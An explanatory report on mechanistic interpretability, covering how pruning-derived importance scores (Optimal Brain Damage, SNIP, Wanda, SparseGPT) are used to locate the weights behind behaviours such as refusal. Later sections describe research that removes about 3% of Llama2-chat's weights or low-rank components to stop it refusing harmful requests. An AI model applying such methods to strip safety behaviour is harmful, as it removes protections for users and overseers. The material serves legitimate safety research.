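# Locating the weights responsible for specific behaviours in language models

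## What it means to locate a behaviour in a model's weights

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Its developers decide how the program multiplies and adds numbers, but training sets the values of billions of those numbers, called weights. A chatbot's behaviours, such as declining to help with malware or naming Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia, come from this arithmetic rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and it is usually unclear which weights they depend on. Finding out is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network.

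If refusals depended on a small, identifiable set of weights, a developer could hold those weights fixed while retraining the model for a new task, and the refusals might survive. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) describe this possibility as a central motive for searching for such weights, though their experiments left them unsure whether such a set exists.

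### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer of the model computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, and after the last layer the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as

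$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. (They leave out normalisation, a rescaling step.) It follows that the final stream is the sum of the starting list and everything the layers have added. This is what makes location thinkable at all, because a researcher can take one contribution away and look at what changes. The effects themselves don't simply add up, though, since every later layer then computes from an altered stream.

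The contributions come from weight matrices. A matrix $W$ turns an input list $x$ into an output list $y$ by the rule

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

so the weight $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly the $j$th input number counts towards the $i$th output number. The weights that produce one output number form a row, and the weights that multiply one input number form a column. The numbers in $x$ and $y$ are activations. They differ with every text the model processes, while the weights stay the same once training ends.

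An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. In each head, a query matrix and a key matrix determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, a value matrix extracts the information to carry over, and an output matrix converts that information into an addition to the stream. Some heads work with a head in an earlier layer to help continue repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, such a head draws on C because C followed the previous B.

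The other half of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. One matrix expands the stream into a longer list of hidden units, a nonlinear function changes each unit (the simplest turns negative numbers into zero), and another matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one hidden unit together with the weights that lead into and out of it. In the gated design that many recent models use, each neuron has two rows of incoming weights and one column of outgoing weights, though rows and columns are swapped in papers that use transposed matrices. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights.

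### How training sets the weights

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For a prompt and a desired response, the usual loss is $-\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is small when the model gives that response a high probability. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that measure how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

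In pretraining, developers do this on a huge body of text, with the next token as the desired response. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate more highly. Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in these later stages. Each version of the weights that developers save along the way is called a checkpoint.

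### Units of location

"Where" can mean several things in a network like this, and researchers have tried most of them:

- A single weight. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, give every weight its own importance score, a number that estimates how much it matters to the chosen output. They took their scoring rules from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a model smaller.
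- A row or column of one matrix. SafeNeuron, one of the four methods that Li and colleagues re-tested, selects these.
- A neuron in an MLP layer, with its incoming and outgoing weights.
- An attention head.
- A whole layer, or several consecutive layers.
- A low-rank component. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of them the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers. Such a component generally runs through the entire matrix, so it is a pattern across the weights and not a subset of them. Wei and colleagues call these components "ranks".

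The word "neuron" is confusing here because papers use it for three of these units. Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight, and SafeNeuron uses it for a row or a column. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, use it for a hidden unit of an MLP layer, and note that it can also refer to a single dimension of any activation. From here on, this report uses "neuron" only for the hidden unit, whatever term the cited paper uses.

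Wei and colleagues tie safe behaviour to about 3% of the weights, and Chen and colleagues tie it to about 5% of the neurons. These findings are not similar, because the first percentage counts individual weights and the second counts neurons, each of which has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights in a gated MLP with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. The two groups also intervened in different ways.

No unit is obviously the right one. Neurons are inconvenient because many respond to several ideas that seem unrelated. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the concepts as "smeared" across the network. Barez and colleagues are more careful, and treat superposition as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large models. If it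 holds, a search restricted to whole neurons will tend to pick up other functions along with the intended one. Searching single weights allows more precision, but one weight on its own means very little to a human reader.

### A behaviour is a set of examples and a measure

Researchers can search for a behaviour such as "refusal" only by looking for the weights that affect some number computed over a set of examples. Barez and colleagues define a behaviour accordingly, as a set of prompts together with a metric that scores the model on them. Changing the prompts or the metric changes the target of the search, even if the paper uses the same word for it.

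The word "refusal", for example, covers at least three things: producing refusal phrases, recognising that a request is harmful, and being unable to produce the harmful answer.

Phrases are the easiest to measure. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response lacks typical refusal wording. But a damaged model may produce gibberish, which this method counts as compliance because it contains no refusal phrases. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier that scores a response from 0 to 1 for both willingness and specific, relevant content, so gibberish should score close to zero. This matters because some of the paper's altered models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

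Recognising that a request is harmful is also separate from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They computed two directions in the residual stream (a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the stream's numbers), one associated with harmful requests and the other with refusing. They then gave the models harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether each request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes. When the refusal direction was added, the models still answered "No", which is the wording of a refusal but also the correct judgement. If the models had a single signal for harmfulness and refusal, the two additions should have had the same effect.

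Orgad and colleagues report that they greatly reduced models' ability to produce harmful answers, while the models still recognised harmful requests, refused them and explained the risks. So a claim to have found "the refusal weights" means little unless we know whether the researchers measured the model's recognition of harmful requests, its refusals, or its ability to produce harmful answers.

The choice of examples matters too. Wei and colleagues prepared one set with complete refusals and another with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The weights behind the opening words may not be the same as those behind the explanation that follows.

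### Four tests for a claimed location

Suppose a method identifies a part $S$ of the model as responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can check this claim in four ways, and $S$ can do well on one check and badly on another.

Necessity means that removing the part stops the behaviour. Removal, or ablation, usually means setting the part to zero, though some researchers substitute average values or values from another prompt. With $M$ for the average score on the behaviour, Barez and colleagues define

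$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model without } S)}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

A value near 1 means that the behaviour is gone. The number needs a control, because removing enough of anything will damage a model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this control into a statistical test for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. To pass, removing the candidate circuit must do more harm than removing a random one, with at least a stated probability. Removal can also understate a circuit's role. If the model has a second route to the same output, removing the first may change little, even though the first produced the output before the removal.

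Sufficiency means that intervening on the part alone produces the behaviour. In the strict test, a researcher keeps only $S$ working, replaces everything else with reference values, and measures what fraction of the original score remains. Small sets of weights can hardly pass this test. Orgad and colleagues say that their selected weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses. A milder test is to transplant the part into a model that lacks the behaviour. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of their selected neurons from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. They report that the recipient then recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety performance, while random neurons, matched in number layer by layer, had no effect. Passing this test supports a much weaker claim than passing the strict one, because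 the recipient model supplied grammar, vocabulary and everything else. Both claims are often called sufficiency, but they should more often have separate names.

A part of a model may be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and still contain weights that contribute nothing to it. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) treats minimality, the absence of such weights, as a separate property.

An effect is specific if other parts of the model, or other abilities, do not show it. Barez and colleagues measure side effects on other abilities by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours.

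A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of questions about capital cities correctly. Removing one particular attention head lowers accuracy to 9%, while removing a random head lowers it by a point or two. The head's necessity is 1 − 9/90 = 0.9. But removing it also lowers accuracy on questions about currencies from 80% to 8%, while accuracy on spelling stays at 95%. The drops are 81, 72 and 0 points, so the head's specificity is 81/153, or about 0.53. A likely explanation is that the head carries the country's name to the end of the question, whatever the question is about, rather than storing capitals. Specificity depends heavily on the choice of controls, and would have been 1 if the researcher had used only spelling.

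A search is stable if it selects much the same part of the model when the data change. Li and colleagues argue that a real "safety region" should not depend on which collection of harmful requests was used to find it. They measure agreement by intersection over union, the number of weights selected every time divided by the number selected at least once, which is 1 when the selections are identical. Li and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap. Barez and colleagues would also want the result not to depend on random seeds, method settings or how the prompts are paraphrased.

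Few claims pass everything. Barez and colleagues remark that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

### Carrying a signal and creating it

"Where" can also refer either to the activations that carry a signal while the model runs or to the weights that training changed to create that signal. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence about activations cannot establish which weights create the signal, because a component may look decisive when it only collects or amplifies what earlier components supplied.

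The developers of the invented model fine-tune it to name the capital of a newly founded country, and in this example the fine-tuning changes only a few neurons in an early layer. In the tuned model, those neurons add something to the stream at the country's name, and the attention head carries it to the end of the question, as it does for every other country. The head's weights are the same in both models, so copying them from the tuned model into the original has no effect. Copying the head's activation into a run of the original model (a form of activation patching) does produce the new capital, which makes the head look like the source of the new behaviour.

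Ablation would mislead her here too. Zeroing the head's weights in the tuned model stops it from giving the new answer, so those weights are necessary for the behaviour, but fine-tuning produced the behaviour by changing other weights.

Sun and colleagues exchange weights between two versions of a model and describe their findings as relative to that pair. Such a comparison cannot identify weights that pretraining set and fine-tuning left unchanged, however much the behaviour depends on them.

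## Scoring weights by size, activation and gradient

Most of the importance scores that researchers use to search for a behaviour's weights come from pruning, where engineers ranked weights by importance to decide which ones they could delete without harm. Researchers can use the same rankings to find the most important weights. The scores differ because engineers defined harm in different ways.

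### Optimal Brain Damage

One natural measure of a weight's importance is how much the loss rises when the weight becomes zero. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla called this the weight's saliency. To measure it directly, they would have had to delete each weight in turn and run the data again, which they thought far too slow even for their digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable weights. They estimated it with a Taylor expansion instead, which predicts the loss near the current weights from its slope and curvature there:

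$$\Delta L \approx \sum_k g_k\,\Delta w_k + \tfrac12\sum_k h_{kk}\,(\Delta w_k)^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{k\neq l} h_{kl}\,\Delta w_k\,\Delta w_l$$

Here $\Delta w_k$ is the change in weight $k$, $g_k$ is the gradient for that weight, and $h_{kk}$ is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. The values $h_{kl}$ describe how pairs of weights interact. The matrix of all $h$ values is the Hessian.

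Le Cun and colleagues kept only the middle term. Once training has converged, the loss is at a minimum and the gradient is zero, so the first term vanishes. They ignored the interactions because the Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. Deleting weight $k$ means $\Delta w_k = -w_k$, which leaves the score

$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

A large weight can have low saliency if the loss is nearly flat in its direction. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss far less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The predicted and actual losses agreed for about the first 800 deletions, some 30% of the weights, after which the neglected interactions between weights began to matter. Each score estimates the effect of deleting one weight alone, so adding up the scores for a large group of weights is risky.

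In a separate experiment, Le Cun and colleagues used the scores to decide that they could remove a whole layer from a larger network. Removing it raised the squared error on new digits by 50%, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer of them. A ranking of weights that suits one measure of performance may not suit another, even on the same task.

*Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1993) introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor to Optimal Brain Damage that takes interactions between weights into account. In tests on a small network trained to compute XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, Optimal Brain Surgeon always deleted the correct weights, while Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size sometimes deleted the wrong ones. The paper also warns that small weights can be necessary for low error, a possibility that has since become important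 for language models.

### Magnitude and retraining

Engineers still adopted the simpler score, magnitude, which is just $|W_{ij}|$ and takes almost no computation. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold and then retrained the rest, often over several rounds. They cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and another, VGG-16, from 138 million to 10.3 million, without losing accuracy.

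These results depended heavily on retraining. With it, accuracy held until about a tenth of the weights remained, but without it, accuracy began to drop when about a third remained. The results show that a retrained network can stay accurate without its small weights, not that the original network made no use of them. They are therefore of little help in finding which weights the original network uses for a behaviour.

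Language models are harder to prune, partly because retraining them is so expensive. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, kept its accuracy when magnitude pruning removed up to about 10% of its weights, but collapsed beyond 30%. A likely reason is that a few values in a large model's residual stream are about 100 times bigger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these values can contribute more to the output than a large weight elsewhere in the same row of the weight matrix.

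### SNIP

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to prune a network before training it at all. At that stage the sizes of the weights are random and the loss is nowhere near a minimum, so neither of the older scores is much use. They attached a switch $c_j$ to each weight, equal to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone, and computed how fast the loss changes as the switch moves away from 1. By the chain rule, this comes to the weight times its gradient, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) spells out:

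$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right| = \left|\,w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the score for every weight. Lee and colleagues removed 99% of the weights of a small digit classifier and trained the rest. The pruned network had an error of 1.1%, compared with 0.9% for the full network.

The score was originally designed to identify which weights to keep, based on whether training could still affect the loss through them. Wei and colleagues later used it to explain a finished model.

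### SparseGPT and Wanda

Frantar and Alistarh did without the loss altogether. For each weight matrix, they tried to keep the outputs close to what they had been:

$$\min_{M,\,\widehat W}\ \big\|\,W X - (M \odot \widehat W)\,X\,\big\|_2^2$$

$X$ contains the inputs the matrix receives while the model processes some sample texts, known as the calibration data. $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones that marks which weights to delete, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\widehat W$ contains the remaining weights, which the method may adjust. The score for a weight comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon:

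$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

This is the error left in output $i$ after the other weights in the row have compensated for the deletion as fully as possible. Frantar and Alistarh used this method to remove 50 to 60% of OPT-175B's weights with little loss of accuracy.

Wanda, a simpler method from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, leaves the surviving weights as they are. Its score is

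$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of the $j$th input over all the calibration tokens. Zeroing $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ at each token, so the Wanda score is exactly the overall size of that change. Sun, Liu and colleagues show that the SparseGPT score reduces to the square of this one if $H$ is treated as diagonal, which means ignoring correlations between inputs. They also describe Wanda as a local relative of Optimal Brain Damage, with the error in one output taking the place of the whole network's loss.

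Wanda's simpler scoring works almost as well as SparseGPT's. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with magnitude scoring.

For locating a behaviour, the more important difference is that SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for a deletion, while Wanda does not. Suppose two inputs to a row are always equal. SparseGPT will rate the weight on each input as nearly worthless, because deleting either weight does no harm if its value is added to the other. Wanda may rate both highly. Ablation tests normally don't adjust the remaining weights, so Wanda's score is closer to what they measure.

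Wanda also compares weights only within a row, and deletes the same share of each row. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that, for language models, this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer, though not for image classifiers. Wei and colleagues use the same rule to search for safety weights. Before any further filtering, such a search selects the same share of every row, so it can't show that a behaviour depends on some rows more than others.

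### One weight, three factors

The scores turn out to be closely related. Take a single token position, where output $i$ is $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, and write $\delta_i$ for $\partial L/\partial y_i$, the effect on the loss of a small change in that output. The weight $W_{ij}$ can influence the loss only through $y_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j$$

At that position, then:

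- magnitude is $|W_{ij}|$;
- Wanda is $|W_{ij}|\,|x_j|$;
- SNIP is $|W_{ij}|\,|x_j|\,|\delta_i|$.

The saliency score in Optimal Brain Damage has the same structure. Le Cun and colleagues showed that the curvature of the loss with respect to a weight $W_{ij}$ equals its curvature with respect to the output $y_i$, times the square of the input $x_j$. The saliency is therefore $\tfrac12\,\kappa_i\,W_{ij}^2\,x_j^2$, where $\kappa_i$ is $\partial^2 L/\partial y_i^2$. This is the squared Wanda score times $\tfrac12\,\kappa_i$.

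An invented row with three weights, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, shows what each factor does. The inputs to these weights differ in size between when the model is refusing a request and when it is doing arithmetic.

| Weight (= magnitude) | Input size, refusal | Wanda score, refusal | Input size, arithmetic | Wanda score, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
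| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Magnitude ranks the weights in the same order for both behaviours, with the weight of magnitude 2.0 first. The Wanda score ranks the smallest weight first for refusal and last for arithmetic.

Now suppose $\delta_i$ is 0.5 during arithmetic and zero during refusal. The SNIP scores for arithmetic are 3.0, 0.25 and 0.025, half the Wanda scores. For refusal they are all zero. Neither magnitude nor Wanda reflects this difference in $\delta_i$, because neither uses information about what happens after the row produces its output.

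This could easily happen in a real network. Suppose the row feeds a hidden unit in an MLP that turns negative numbers into zero, and that during refusal the three inputs are 0.1, 1 and −20. The row's output is 0.2 + 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.3, so the unit produces zero, and it would still do so if the row's output changed slightly.

The example also shows that, at a single position, $\delta_i$ multiplies the score of every weight in a row by the same number, so SNIP and Wanda rank the row's weights identically unless $\delta_i$ is zero. They can disagree within a row only when the scores combine several positions. A search that compares weights row by row therefore loses much of the extra information in the gradient.

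### What the weights show on their own

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) classifies magnitude as a data-free method because it needs no examples. Ranking weights by magnitude gives the same order for every behaviour, so magnitude alone cannot distinguish the weights behind refusals from those behind arithmetic, however well it works for compression.

A weight's magnitude partly reflects the training data, because training on that data produced it. When Han and colleagues pruned a digit classifier by magnitude, the surviving first-layer weights were mostly connected to the middle of the image, where people write digits. But magnitude reflects the training set as a whole. When Lee and colleagues instead computed SNIP scores for a similar network from 100 images of a single digit, the surviving weights traced the shape of that digit.

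A search can find something specific without running the model on examples. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) searched the weights by meaning. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers with one entry for each dimension of the residual stream. The incoming weights of an MLP neuron form a list of the same length, and so do its outgoing weights. The researchers took the embedding of "CEO" and looked for the neurons whose weights had the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two lists, which scoring by magnitude ignores.

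To test the result, they ablated the 2% of neurons closest to "CEO" in OPT-6.7B by zeroing their incoming weights. The model's accuracy in naming companies' chief executives was then 7%, compared with 87% after ablating the same number of random neurons, and its accuracy on national capitals stayed at 100%. The effect was less specific in GPT-NeoX-20B, where accuracy on chief executives was 14% but accuracy on capitals fell to 71%. Searching with the token "0" worked for arithmetic in two large models and less well in GPT-NeoX.

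A behaviour is harder to turn into a query than chief executives, which have a word of their own. For toxic language, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used the average embedding of 24 toxic words. Ablating the outgoing weights of the closest 1% of neurons reduced toxic output by more than 35%, while ablating random ones made no difference. Ablating incoming weights had no significant effect. In the 6.7-billion-weight model, ablating the outgoing weights also made predictions of ordinary text much worse. Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) rose from 8.6 to 64.1.

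The search also assumes that weights throughout the model use roughly the same coordinates as the embeddings. It was less reliable for attention weights, and the version in the paper doesn't handle the gated MLPs that many recent models have. It also seems poorly suited to locating refusal. A search for "sorry" might well find weights that help produce the word, but there is no obvious reason it would find the weights used to recognise a harmful request.

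### Signed and absolute scores

SNIP's absolute value hides a distinction that matters for locating a behaviour. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the first term of the Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta L \approx -\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

If the loss measures how unlikely the model is to give a certain refusal, a positive value means that deleting the weight should make the refusal less likely, and a negative value means that deleting it should make the refusal more likely. Weights with values of +0.3 and −0.3 have the same SNIP score, although deleting them should have opposite effects.

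Lee and colleagues had a good reason to discard the score's sign. In an untrained network, a weight with a strong effect on the loss is worth keeping whatever the sign, because training can still change the weight. They contrast their score with earlier ones from the late 1980s and 1990, which kept the sign to find the elements whose removal would do the least damage. Their reason doesn't apply to a trained model. A researcher who wants the weights that produce refusals should consider the sign, because a set chosen by absolute score may include weights that oppose refusing. Ablating that set might change the behaviour less than expected from its scores.

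A second problem is cancellation. Over a text with many positions $t$, the gradient is a sum:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_i(t)\,x_j(t)$$

Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives an input of 1 at two positions, and $\delta_i$ is 0.4 at one and −0.4 at the other. The gradient is zero, so the SNIP score is too. The Wanda score is $0.5\times\sqrt2$, or about 0.7, because squared inputs can't cancel. Both scores are correct, because deleting the weight leaves the total loss unchanged, to a first approximation, but makes one part of the response more likely and another less likely.

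The same thing can happen between examples. Wei and colleagues therefore take the absolute value for each example first and average afterwards:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\big|\,W_{ij}\,\nabla_{W_{ij}}L(x)\,\big|$$

A weight that helps with one refusal and hinders another then keeps a high score. Positions within a single response can still cancel.

The order of averaging and taking the absolute value matters especially when the examples are the model's own answers, as in Wei and colleagues' safety data for the smaller of their two models. When responses are random samples from a model's own distribution, the expected gradient of $-\log p$ is exactly zero for every weight, because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. Averaging the gradients over many such samples before taking the absolute value would therefore leave mostly sampling noise.

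The two scores also cover different parts of the text. Wei and colleagues compute the Wanda score only from activations in the model's response, so it doesn't measure a weight's effect while the model reads the prompt, where the weight may perhaps help the model recognise harm. The SNIP loss is also computed only on the response, but its gradient runs back through attention to the prompt's positions, so a weight that matters only there can still score highly. Given the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, the choice of score may partly determine which of the two a search finds.

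### Why a small gradient can mislead

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero for every weight, even weights whose deletion would badly damage the model. Le Cun and colleagues therefore used curvature instead, whereas SNIP uses the gradient.

A loss with one weight shows how a gradient-only estimate can fail. Let $L(w) = \tfrac12\cdot 3\,(w-2)^2$, which has its minimum at $w = 2$, and suppose that training stopped slightly past it, at $w = 2.1$. The gradient there is 0.3, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss from deleting the weight is $-2.1 \times 0.3 = -0.63$. The loss actually rises by 5.985, so the estimate has both the wrong size and the wrong sign. The curvature term, $\tfrac12\cdot 3\cdot 2.1^2 = 6.615$, accounts for the whole difference because this loss is exactly quadratic.

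A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a weight, but deleting the weight can be a large change. This also affects the hidden unit in the earlier example, which produced zero during refusal and had a SNIP score of zero for every weight in its row. Deleting the weight of 0.1 removes its contribution of −2.0, so the row's output becomes 0.7 and the unit switches on. Wanda correctly ranked this weight first for refusal in this case, although its score uses no information about the unit.

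How much this matters in a real search depends on the examples. Training at best brings the average loss on the training data near a minimum, so individual examples can still have sizeable gradients. Taking absolute values for each example before averaging prevents these gradients from cancelling out. The estimate can still be inaccurate for large changes to a weight, so a high score is only a reason to test the weight by deleting it.

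In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that a plain gradient score treats all weights as if they would change by the same amount, while SNIP treats them as if they would change in proportion to their size. Their own score multiplies the gradient by a standard deviation, which estimates how far the weight is likely to move, and replaces the usual loss with a second model's judgement of whether the responses are safe.

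This criticism is fair for finding weights that could disturb safety during fine-tuning. It has less force for deletion, because deleting a weight of 2 always changes it by 2, so the size of the change doesn't have to be assumed. Qi and colleagues compare the scores by adding random noise to the selected weights rather than deleting them, so they test SNIP and Wanda on a somewhat different task from the one they were meant for. Their change of measure seems the more broadly useful idea, because a loss on fixed refusals rewards one particular wording, while a model can decline a request in many ways.

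### The calibration data decide what counts as important

Every score except magnitude depends on the examples used to compute it. In *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues examined how much the choice of examples changes the scores. They scored every weight in Llama2-7B by multiplying it by a gradient, as in SNIP, but took the gradient of the logit for the model's most likely next token instead of the loss. They then compared the scores from different datasets by cosine similarity.

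Different kinds of text gave similar scores in roughly the first 12 of the model's 32 layers, but the scores diverged in later layers. Averaged over layers 20 to 30, questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a similarity of 0.70 with other MMLU questions, 0.57 with questions from SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and only 0.18 with programming tasks. Format may explain some of this, since MMLU and SIQA are both multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain all of it, because PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical tasks, had a similarity of only 0.28 with MMLU.

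If different tasks rely on different weights, then pruning with one task's data should protect that task. Wang and colleagues removed half the weights of three models with a version of Wanda, using either MMLU or SIQA as calibration data. These were the accuracies on the two tests afterwards:

| Model | MMLU accuracy, calibrated on MMLU | MMLU accuracy, calibrated on SIQA | SIQA accuracy, calibrated on MMLU | SIQA accuracy, calibrated on SIQA |
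|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 35.2% | 34.8% | 42.2% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 44.9% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 34.8% | 29.3% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

Calibrating on MMLU data improved accuracy on MMLU in all three models, by about five percentage points in two of them. The evidence for SIQA is much weaker, with one small gain, one tie and one small loss. Wang and colleagues say that, except in Llama2-7B, calibrating on SIQA always helped on SIQA and two related tests, but their figures include several ties. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test had 256 questions. If so, the gain on SIQA is two questions, and even the larger gains on MMLU are only 12 and 14.

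The choice of calibration data clearly changes the scores, and probably changes which abilities survive, though modestly when the tasks are as similar as these. The overlap makes it harder to use the scores to locate a behaviour. A weight may have a high Wanda score on refusals because it helps the model to refuse or because its inputs are large in any English sentence, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

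## Separating a behaviour's weights from those every task uses

To refuse a request, a model has to understand it, recognise that it is harmful and write a grammatical reply. Almost everything else the model does also requires understanding text and writing grammatically, so the weights with the highest importance scores on refusals include many that are not specific to refusing.

Ranking weights by their importance to one behaviour can also pick out weights that every task uses. Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest Wanda or SNIP scores on refusals from Llama2-7B-chat, and its average accuracy on six tests of reading, science and common sense fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests have two possible answers per question and the other three normally have four. The model also stopped refusing, but a model this badly damaged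 probably can't write a coherent refusal, or much else, so the result is very weak evidence about where refusal lies.

The usual remedy is to score each part of the model twice, once on target data that show the behaviour and once on comparison data that show other abilities, and then look for parts that matter much more for the target data. Researchers have combined the two scores in several ways.

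### Set difference

Wei and colleagues rank the weights in each row by their scores on refusals, and again by their scores on ordinary instructions. If $T$ contains the top weights in the refusal ranking and $C$ the top weights in the ordinary one, they attribute refusal to the set difference

$$S = T \setminus C$$

which is $T$ with every member of $C$ taken out.

Suppose $T = \{1,2,3,4\}$ and $C = \{1,2,7\}$, where the numbers label weights in one row. The difference $T \setminus C$ is $\{3,4\}$. The sets share two weights and contain five distinct weights in total, so their intersection over union (the Jaccard index) is 2/5.

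The result depends heavily on the cut-offs. Weight 3 would stay in the difference even if it came fourth in the ordinary ranking, barely behind weight 7, and weight 1 would drop out even if it mattered far more for refusing than weights 3 and 4 do.

### Refusal in the Llama-2-chat models

Wei and colleagues built their target data by recording how Llama2-7B-chat refused 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench. They kept another 100 instructions for testing. Their comparison data came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of general instructions with helpful answers, from which they removed anything related to safety. They computed each score from 128 examples and studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama2-chat.

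Removing the weights or low-rank components separated in this way largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. The separated weights made up about 3% of the total.

Separating the weights preserved much more of the general ability, but not all of it. For the larger sets of weights that Wei and colleagues list, the 7B model's accuracy on these tests was between 0.51 and 0.53, a loss of roughly a quarter to a third of its accuracy above chance.

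Wei and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs and compared the results among sets smaller than 3% of the weights. They showed that a set this small is enough to disrupt refusals, but refusing may use more than 3% of the weights.

They repeated the search using only the opening judgement of each refusal and found a very similar trade-off between lost refusals and lost accuracy. This suggests that the opening contains most of the information the search uses, though the two searches may have found different weights that perform similarly.

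Refusal weights overlapped less with ordinary weights in MLP layers than in attention layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that MLP layers hold more differentiated knowledge. Set difference can therefore reveal differences between layers that a single ranking by row can't.

They also removed the weights with the lowest refusal scores. The 7B model became slightly harder to attack, and they concluded that those weights may undermine safety. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their use of absolute scores, which should give a high score to a weight that strongly opposes refusing. In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made attacks easier.

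### Orthogonal projection

A refusal might depend on a pattern that runs through a whole matrix, in which case no small subset of its weights will isolate it. Wei and colleagues developed a method called ActSVD to look for such patterns. It starts from the outputs $WX$ that a matrix $W$ produces while the model writes its responses, where $X$ contains the inputs. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds perpendicular directions in these outputs and orders them by how much of the outputs' total size they account for. If the columns of $U$ are the top $r$ directions, then

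$$\widehat W = UU^\top W$$

is the best approximation to $W$ on those data that uses at most $r$ simple components. The factor $UU^\top$ is a projection: it keeps the part of an output that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest.

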